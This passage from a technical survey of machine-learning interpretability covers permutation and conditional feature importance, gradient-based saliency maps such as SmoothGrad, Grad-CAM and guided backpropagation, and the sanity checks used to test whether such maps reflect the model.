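| Retraining importance | New information beyond all the others? | The models are ideal for squared error or cross-entropy | The models are ideal for cross-entropy |
| Relative importance | New information beyond a chosen set? | The feature is independent of those outside the set, among examples with the same target and the same values in the set | The same, and this also holds without fixing the target, and the model is ideal for cross-entropy |

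The condition for permutation importance requires the features to be independent both overall and once we know the outcome. The two switches of the staircase lamp are independent overall, but they become dependent once we know the state of the lamp, because they must match if it is on. Each switch scores 0.5 even though neither is informative alone.

A zero score can show that a feature carries no information about the target only if the loss is cross-entropy, because the ideal model for squared error predicts only the target's average for given inputs. Suppose x2 sets the average of y and x1 sets how widely y varies around it. The ideal squared-error model ignores x1, so x1 scores zero even though it carries information about y.

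These results partly help the data scientist with the bike rentals. Retraining importance indicates that the weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday each add information that the other features lack. A high place in her permutation ranking doesn't show that a feature adds such information, or even that it is related to rentals. However, her forest is not an ideal model, and a small non-zero score might be due to chance.

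Conditional importance has the fewest conditions in the table, but it assumes that the replacement values follow the feature's true distribution given the other features. In practice, an analyst has to estimate that distribution.

### Detecting extrapolation and drawing better values

Conditional importance is slow for forests with many training examples, so it would help to know when ordinary shuffling is good enough. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests. Each tree bases its prediction for an example on the training examples in the same final rectangle. The test measures the average distance between a shuffled example and those training examples, over all trees. A long distance indicates extrapolation.

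Shuffling even an independent feature produces some distance, so Foote and Krizanc add a dummy feature of random numbers before training and compare the distances from shuffling each real feature with those from shuffling the dummy. They then repeatedly swap the two distances at random within each example. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions that give a difference as large as the observed one, and a low p-value is a warning about the feature's importance score.

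The method was tested on simulated targets that were sums of eight features plus noise. With two features correlated at 0.75, the p-values for the pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair made from the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These depend on each other completely but have zero correlation, so a correlation table would not show their dependence.

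In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated blocks of three. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, and conditional importance ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct, but every feature has the same coefficient and variance, so by the linear formula all eight should have a permutation importance of 2. In a perfect model, conditional importance would be 2 for the independent features and about 0.71 for the rest. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure, and extrapolation explains only part of the reversal.

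On a dataset of 178 Italian wines, the test gave low p-values to several of the features that mattered most for identifying the grape variety, including alcohol and colour intensity. The test works poorly with many features because distances between examples become too similar to compare. In simulations with 10 to 250 features, the p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features increased, so the warning grew weaker. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc combined 630 genes into seven components before running the test. The evidence was weaker, partly because only 34 patients were left for testing. Still, the three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance.

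Borgonovo and colleagues try to draw better replacement values. The method of shuffling prediction errors can still produce impossible values. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the prediction for one example is 0.95, adding another example's error of 0.1 gives 1.05. They prevent this with a transformation:

1. Replace each value of every feature with its rank, and each rank with the matching point on a standard normal curve.
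2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features, and record the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to ranks, and the ranks back to values of the original feature.

Step 4 can only return values within the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features jointly follow a normal distribution after step 1. In the ten-feature simulation, the procedure brought the scores for the linear model and the network close to the true conditional values, while the forest's scores varied more. The simulated features had a Gaussian copula, so real data are a harder test.

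They also applied the method to the Boston Housing data, which record house prices and 13 features of each neighbourhood. They trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, which ranked that feature first, but with the new replacement values its importance was only 0.72. This drop proves little by itself, because conditional importance shrinks for any correlated feature. The predictions are better evidence, because ordinary shuffling gave many that were far outside the range of real prices, and the new method removed most of them. When Borgonovo and colleagues computed Shapley values for one cheap house with the same regression, it predicted a price of about minus one million dollars for some of the artificial inputs.

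Extrapolation had a small effect on the importance scores of the random forest trained on these data, and in the neural network it mostly inflated the scores of two features that already ranked at the top. The regression with interactions was the most accurate of the three models, so accuracy did not indicate which model's scores needed correcting.

### The case for shuffling a fixed model

Ordinary permutation importance has a reasonable defence. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes an R package, distinguishes the importance of a feature to a fitted model, to a training procedure, and to the process that generated the data. The irrelevant feature in the model x1 − x2 is a false positive only in the third sense, because the model does use x1. If a faulty sensor sent random values of x1 while x2 stayed correct, the squared error would rise by exactly 2. Conditional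 importance would be zero, so it would not reveal this risk.

Zhu and Apley also want to explain a given model, and they argue that its feature importance scores should not depend on correlations that may later disappear. Suppose a model adds two features that were strongly negatively correlated in the training data. Its predictions hardly varied on that data, but changing either feature alone still changes the prediction, and an engineer who can set the two separately needs to know that. They want a score that reflects how the model uses a feature without relying on untested predictions.

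One solution uses accumulated local effects. This method divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each example, it moves the feature's value to each end of its interval, keeps the other features fixed, and records the difference between the two predictions. Averaging the differences within each interval and then adding up the averages across intervals gives a curve of the feature's effect, and the variance of that curve is one measure of importance. Because no value moves further than the width of an interval, the model only predicts for examples close to real ones. A second version adds up the differences along many separate paths instead of averaging them first, so it also includes interactions.

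For a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. This is half of ordinary permutation importance, so it gives the same ranking. Zhu and Apley found that their method's rankings agreed with those from shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it did not. Their method can also be orders of magnitude faster.

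Borgonovo and colleagues had mixed results with two simpler scores based on the same idea. One ranked the ten simulated features in the wrong order, and they concede that extrapolation still affects it. The other scored x1 and x2 the same as x3, x4 and x5 despite the correlation. Zhu and Apley would consider that tie correct, but it disagrees with the conditional values that Borgonovo and colleagues used as the truth.

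Accumulated local effects can still assign importance to irrelevant features. In the model x1 − x2, they give x1 an importance of 1, because the prediction rises by one unit for each unit of x1. They measure how a model responds to a feature better than shuffling does, but they don't show whether the feature is related to the target. Ordinary shuffling is still a fair test of what would happen if one input failed at random. For a forest with correlated features, though, much of the result depends on how the trees happened to divide regions without data, which matters only to someone who expects such inputs.

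### Telling a small score from zero

Testing whether a feature adds anything requires a statistical test as well as a score. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) explains why a t-test on the change in loss for each example fails for conditional and retraining importance. If a feature is useless given the others, an ideal model ignores it, so the loss does not change for any example. The t-test divides the average change by its estimated standard error. Here both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows the distribution that the test assumes.

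Earlier remedies add a small amount to the variance, or use sign or rank tests on data held out from training. Both make real effects harder to detect, especially in small datasets. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid splitting the data by comparing the model's losses on two altered copies of each example, instead of comparing its loss on original data with its loss on altered data. In the first copy, they replace the feature with a prediction from the other features plus a shuffled prediction error. In the second, the prediction also uses the target. If the feature adds no information about the target beyond the other features, the target doesn't help predict the feature, so the two copies have the same distribution and either is equally likely to have the lower loss. If the feature matters, the second copy tends to be closer to the original and to have the lower loss. A sign or rank test can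 then compare the two losses.

A related procedure selects a set of features while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. Both guarantees hold for any model and any sample size if the predictions of the feature are exactly right. Analysts have to estimate those predictions. For that case, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove weaker results and conjecture that the control still holds when the model and the predictions are both accurate enough.

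The choice of method for drawing replacement values also limits these tests. Burk and colleagues compare several methods in their package. Drawing from a multivariate normal distribution is fast but handles only continuous features. Tree-based methods also handle categorical features, and the more flexible of them, adversarial random forests, take more computing time. To study a training procedure instead of one fitted model, the analyst must also retrain on repeated samples of the data, and the package issues a warning if there are fewer than ten.

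## What does a saliency map measure?

Simonyan and colleagues computed the original kind of saliency map, the plain gradient map, in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every input value. This takes one backward pass through the layers, like the passes that training uses.
3. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so it has three gradients. Take the largest absolute value as the pixel's score.

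A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 scores 0.7, the largest of their absolute values. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the logit.

The method comes from an analogy with linear models, where the size of a weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the logit. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. A pixel therefore scores high if a small change to it would change the logit a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their method learned only from image labels and had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning method, which learned from more than image labels, had an error of 29.9%.

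The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which is different from the effect of removing it. Suppose a logit equals 2a + b, where pixel a has brightness 0.1 and pixel b has brightness 0.9. The gradient scores are 2 and 1, so a ranks first. But turning pixel a black lowers the logit by only 0.2, while turning pixel b black lowers it by 0.9. The ranking reverses because b starts out brighter, even though the linear approximation is exact here. In a real network, the gradient can also change as the pixel darkens.

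### Saturation

The plant model's water term is an extreme case of this. Sundararajan and colleagues write it as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the plant example, the model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient was zero for the plant with two litres of water.

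Blacking out pixels one at a time can also miss pixels that matter. If the output is min(a + b, 1) and pixels a and b both equal 1, both gradients are zero, and blacking out either pixel alone changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1.

Researchers still use plain gradient maps despite this. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) applies them to networks that estimate cosmological parameters from images, and describes the maps as noisy and prone to saturation. It also uses integrated gradients, which can capture the slope before the network's output flattens.

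### Why the maps look noisy

On photographs, plain gradient maps usually look like scattered dots that only roughly follow the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply that its value at any one point means little.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" gives some evidence that the gradient fluctuates rapidly. The paper tracks the gradient for one pixel as an image moves in a random direction, over a distance so short that the first and last images look identical. The gradient swings widely compared with the largest gradient in the image, even though the network classifies every image along the path correctly. Such swings are unsurprising in a ReLU network, because its slope jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

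A function's gradient can vary widely while its value barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this by adding a low-amplitude, high-frequency sine wave to a network's loss. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

Display choices also affect how a saliency map looks. A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the others, which can make the rest of the map look almost black unless the user caps them. Smilkov and colleagues suggest a cap at the 99th percentile. Signed values work well for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps, perhaps because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign.

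### Logit maps and probability maps

The gradient of a class's probability usually gives a different map from the gradient of its logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two are related. If z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities, then for class c and pixel x

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_i · ∂z_i/∂x)

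The sum runs over all classes. It is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, so a pixel scores highly only if it affects class c's logit differently from the others. Take the classifier with logits of 2 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 0.88:

| Effect of brightening the pixel | Gradient of the first logit | Gradient of the first probability |
|---|---|---|
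| Raises the first logit at a rate of 1 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Raises the second logit at a rate of 1 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Raises both logits at a rate of 1 | 1 | 0 |

A logit map is more useful for finding what in the picture affects the network's "cat" score, while a probability map is more useful for finding why the network classified the picture as "cat" rather than "dog".

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities because the training loss depends on them, but probabilities saturate. With logits of 10 and 0, the factor of 0.105 in the table falls to about 0.00005. With two classes, every pixel's value shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking within one map stays the same, but the values become tiny and hard to compare between images. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest logits for methods that depend on the gradient at a single point.

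### Gradient times input

This variant multiplies each input value by its gradient. In a linear model, the product is the amount the feature adds to the output, so in the 2a + b example the scores are 0.2 and 0.9, which match the effects of turning each pixel black.

The match doesn't hold for saturated functions. For the plant that received two litres of water and one dose of fertiliser, the scores are 2 × 0 = 0 for water and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for fertiliser. They add up to 0.5, although the model predicts 1.5 cm.

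When the gradient is multiplied by the input, an input value of zero always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball correctly. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used had the average image subtracted from its inputs, so the pixels that always score zero there would be those that match the average image. The product also tends to look sharper than the plain gradient, but some of that sharpness comes from edges in the photograph.

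### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

M is the gradient map, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients.

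Averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of an input gives exactly the gradient of a second model, whose output at each input is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that input. This removes rapid ripples, so with σ = 0.01 the wave 0.01·sin(1000x) practically disappears. Averaging helps much less with saturation. If we add noise with σ = 0.5 to the plant's two litres of water, only about 2% of the copies fall below one litre, where water has any effect, so water scores 0.02.

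SmoothGrad needs n backward passes instead of one, and some of the noisy copies are impossible images. In about half of them, a fully white pixel becomes brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that these out-of-range values add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.62%. As with shuffling, part of the score then reflects how the model extrapolates to unrealistic inputs.

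### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution to find the image patterns that activate units deep inside a network. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined it with ordinary backpropagation and called the result guided backpropagation.

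All three procedures send a signal backwards from the output, but they differ in what they do at a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal on only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution passes it on only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes it on only if both are positive.

| ReLU's input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
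|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces very clean pictures of outlines, eyes and fur. Springenberg and colleagues tested it on a network without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small region. Guided backpropagation still worked, but deconvolution failed completely because it normally relies on the stored positions of those largest values.

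The clean-looking result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes. Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of the gradient. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so both altered rules block it and x scores zero everywhere, even at x = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1. More generally, a pixel can support a class by suppressing something that counts against that class, and the altered rules can drop that support.

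The maps also depend surprisingly little on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog" in a photograph of both animals. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites tests in which such maps barely changed when researchers randomised the model.

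### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Each filter in a layer produces an activation map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to whole parts of objects but the grid still keeps their rough position:

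weight of map k = average over the grid of ∂(logit of class c)/∂A_k

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ weight of map k × A_k)

A_k is the k-th activation map. Suppose A_1 responds to whiskers and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while A_2 responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.3. A cell where A_1 is 4 and A_2 is 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell where A_1 is 0 and A_2 is 5 scores −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The final map therefore omits evidence against the class.

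In the photograph of the cat and the dog, Grad-CAM highlights only the animal whose class the user chose. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it to draw boxes around objects. With VGG-16, the top-1 localization error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. This test scores a map on whether it locates the object, so the result reflects plausibility as much as faithfulness.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The map may show that the network responded to a cat's head without showing whether the ears or the stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to restore the detail, but the result has the same faults as guided backpropagation.

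Grad-CAM also has logit and probability versions. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the final ReLU, the probability version is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit map and the other classes' logit maps. A region that supports two classes equally therefore adds nothing to the difference between their maps, like the pixel in the last row of the logit table.

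### Different gradients, same classifier

A more basic objection applies to every method that uses the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that adding the same quantity to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the image. For example, if we add five times the brightness of the top-left pixel to every logit of a cat-and-dog classifier, each image still gets the same probabilities, but that pixel's gradient rises by 5 for every class and may now dominate every map. Other functions of the image can add any pattern of gradients.

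They conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own. A logit map of the altered network still correctly describes its logits, but people use those logits only to compute the probabilities. Taking the difference between two logits avoids the problem because the quantity added to both cancels. Using gradients of the probabilities also avoids it.

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, we need to explain why ordinary networks produce maps that resemble objects. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a classifier accidentally contains a model of what images look like. If we exponentiate a class's logit and rescale it to sum to 1 over all possible images, we can treat the result as a probability distribution over images of that class. The logit's gradient is then the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class. Maps should look sensible when this implicit distribution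 is close to the real distribution of those images.

They tested the hypothesis by training four versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training (78.0% accuracy), one had a penalty that moved the implicit distribution towards the real one (72.2%), one had a penalty that moved it away (74.9%), and one had a penalty on large gradients (76.6%). To compare the saliency maps, they replaced each image's lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The maps from the version closer to the real distribution and from the version with small gradients did best, and those from the version further away did worst.

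The results fit the hypothesis, but smoothness might also explain the improvement, because the penalty that moved the distribution closer already contains a penalty on large gradients. Another experiment casts doubt on the test itself. Srinivas and Fleuret used maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network, and the maps from the two best versions did better than the ordinary network's own. One network's map should not explain another network better than that network's own map does, unless a map's score depends partly on how well it finds the object.

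Later work showed that the manipulation is practical. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a classifier so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last layer's grid. This badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) trains networks to concentrate their gradients in the top-left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. The SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became unreadable as well. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) alters text classifiers so that the first token or common words such as "the" get the highest gradient scores. SmoothGrad was just as easy to manipulate, and integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

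These were all deliberate attacks, and they matter to an auditor who relies on a map from a company with something to hide. They don't show that ordinary training adds misleading patterns, although Lerma and Lucas point out that nothing in the usual loss prevents it.

### Gradients on irrelevant pixels

Shah and colleagues used networks that had not been tampered with to test the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. For each image, they ranked the pixels by the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked pixels. They subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's, so a positive difference supports the assumption.

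The difference was positive for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. This shows which pixels a new network can learn from, but the original network may have used others.

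Shah and colleagues tested gradient maps on their BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square patch in the other, with the digit at the top or bottom at random. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks clearly relied on the digit. Their gradient maps nevertheless highlighted both the digit and the patch. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

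Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for a saliency map that also highlights places where the deciding feature appears in other images. Suppose each image has five positions, one containing +1 or −1 and the rest containing 0. A model that adds them up classifies every image correctly, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four that contain 0. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. When half the blocks of an image can contain the signal and half never do, some classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes has a gradient that is equally large on every block that could contain the signal and zero on the rest.

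In the five-position model, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, since adding a little signal to an empty position would change the output. It misleads only readers who take it as a list of what determined the output for this image. Gradient times input would give the correct answer here because the empty positions contain zeros, but the patch in a BlockMNIST image is not empty.

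### Clearer maps from robust networks

Leakage nearly disappeared when Shah and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to make it misclassify them. Maps from these networks highlighted only the digit, and their pixel rankings passed the retraining test on all four sets of real images.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible images, so most small changes to a photograph make it unrealistic. They prove that, for very small changes, a network's gradient points along realistic changes exactly to the extent that the network is insensitive to unrealistic ones. They also prove that an ideal classifier has gradients only on the parts of the image that carry information about the class. A network can classify 99.99% of test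 images correctly and still react to unrealistic changes, because the test images contain none. The second proof assumes that an image divides into an informative part and a background unrelated to the class. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks with many varied classes have no such background.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues explain why saliency maps from robust networks have so few bright pixels in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the logit can change by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. To resist the attack, the network must keep that sum small, and a penalty on a sum of absolute values tends to push many of those values to zero, as the lasso does with weights. They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, under a close variant of adversarial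 training, as the dataset and the network grow and ε shrinks.

The experiments used deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Gradients became sparser as ε increased. Even a small ε had a visible effect with little loss of accuracy, while a larger ε reduced accuracy more. As the theory predicts, training against attacks that limit the total squared change, instead of the change to each pixel, did not make the gradients sparser.

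A sparse map can be unfaithful, since it could consist of a single bright pixel in the wrong place. BlockMNIST provides better evidence of faithfulness because we know which part of each image determines the label. But adversarial training improves the map by changing the network, so the clearer map can't explain the predictions of an ordinary network already in use.

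## Do saliency maps change when the model changes, and only then?

An edge detector is a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness. It contains no neural network, but its pictures look much like some saliency maps. Someone who sees an outline of a bird beside the label "bird" may take the outline for an explanation, even if an edge detector drew it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to catch this mistake in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both assume that a map that stays the same when the model changes can't explain the model.

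### Random weights and random labels

One test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the image until no learned weights remained, comparing the new map with the original at each step. They did this with Inception v3, an image classifier they divided into 17 blocks, and with smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing.

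The other test changes what the network learns. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It could only do this by memorising them, so it did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan stayed the same after we retrained the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be showing what links the scan to its diagnosis.

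"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations of the pixel scores, one with signs and one without. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compared the directions of edges. Comparing a gradient map with pure noise gave scores of almost exactly zero on all four.

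| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Similar picture, different signs | Similar picture, different signs |

Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its product with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights, so a radiologist could not have used it to check what the network had learned.

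The results in the last row of the table are mixed. After the researchers had randomised several blocks, the bird in one photograph was still visible in the integrated gradients map, and the correlation that ignored signs stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

### How black pixels inflated a correlation

An earlier paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that networks with random weights produce much the same maps as trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

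Black pixels can inflate the rank correlation between two integrated gradients maps. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are black, so the same pixels tie for last place in the maps from any two networks. Even if the other pixels had random positive scores, these ties would produce a rank correlation of about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Most or all of the remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the pixel's brightness, since multiplying one image by two random vectors gave a correlation of 0.42.

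The other choice was to ignore signs. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. They added that this meant only that the test had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy, not that the maps were trustworthy.

The correction resolves the numerical comparison better than the visual one. A viewer who sees only the size of each score will still see a digit in the integrated gradients map of a random network, because the method multiplies by the input image, which contains the digit. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours helps, but Sundararajan and Taly agree that how people read such pictures needs more study.

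### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes in a network with random weights. Their simplest case has one layer of filters, a ReLU and an output layer:

1. A filter sends a signal back to a patch of the image only if it responded positively to that patch.
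2. Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that respond positively all lie within 90 degrees of the patch. Their average therefore points in the direction of the patch itself.
3. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds these filters together with positive weights only. The sum is roughly a copy of the patch.
4. Repeating this for every patch redraws the image, whichever class the user chose.

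In the ordinary gradient, about half of the filters in step 3 have negative weights. They cancel the others and leave noise, which is what the map should show for a network that has learned nothing. Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to redraw a patch with an error below 0.1.

The proof does not directly apply to trained weights. But when Nie and colleagues switched to another class in a trained VGG-16, the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution barely changed, while the gradient map changed greatly.

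In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related fault in other methods that alter the backward pass, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it. Some LRP rules keep only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting signal towards the same direction.

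Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its score to the unit directly below it and 30% to that unit's neighbour. A "cat" signal of (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one layer and (0.58, 0.42) after two. A "dog" signal of (0, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.7) and then (0.42, 0.58). After ten layers, both are within 0.0001 of (0.5, 0.5), so the map is almost the same for both classes.

This proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU is not a matrix multiplication, so Sixt and colleagues tested that method experimentally. They sent pairs of random signals back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in place of the class signal. Under guided backpropagation and most of the other altered rules, the two signals came to point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Explaining a random class instead of the correct one also gave almost the same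 map. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods without this fault. DeepLIFT, an altered rule that lets positive and negative contributions interact, did not have the fault.

Sixt and colleagues also found that a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues used had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The original finding that the maps never changed was therefore too strong, although they still did not change when only the last layer was random.

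### Images with only one object

Most images in MNIST and ImageNet show a single object near the centre. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, in which case similar maps for the two networks could both be correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore argues that a good method can fail the sanity check because of the task chosen.

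They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one, they erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete ones. On a complete digit, the guided backpropagation map for this network differed clearly from the map for a random one. In another task, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. Its gradient and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network covered both photographs.

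Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. Their examples show that guided backpropagation depends on what a network has learned, but not that it depends on the class, because training on the new task could change the lower layers as well as the upper ones. If the lower layers stop responding to baboons, guided backpropagation can't reproduce the baboon in its map. A map can depend on the lower layers in this way and still be almost the same for every class, as Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found.

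### Noise gets a good score

The test also has a problem with methods that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method that ignores the model and returns fresh random noise would get one of the best possible scores. One factor of the SSIM for patches A and B is

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, so only C remains on top. For noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the usual C of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.005, which counts as an almost total change.

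Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of the gradient's good score. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes the network a less smooth function, with noisier gradients. It also reports that results depend on how the tester draws the random weights.

A faithful map should also keep some of its structure in this test. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass stays irrelevant even when the layers above are randomised. Networks such as ResNet have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer changes only part of the computation. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

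Strong signals also tend to stay influential after the weights are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. The same bright regions can therefore dominate a map before and after randomisation, so a method whose map changes completely may be less faithful than one whose map changes partly.

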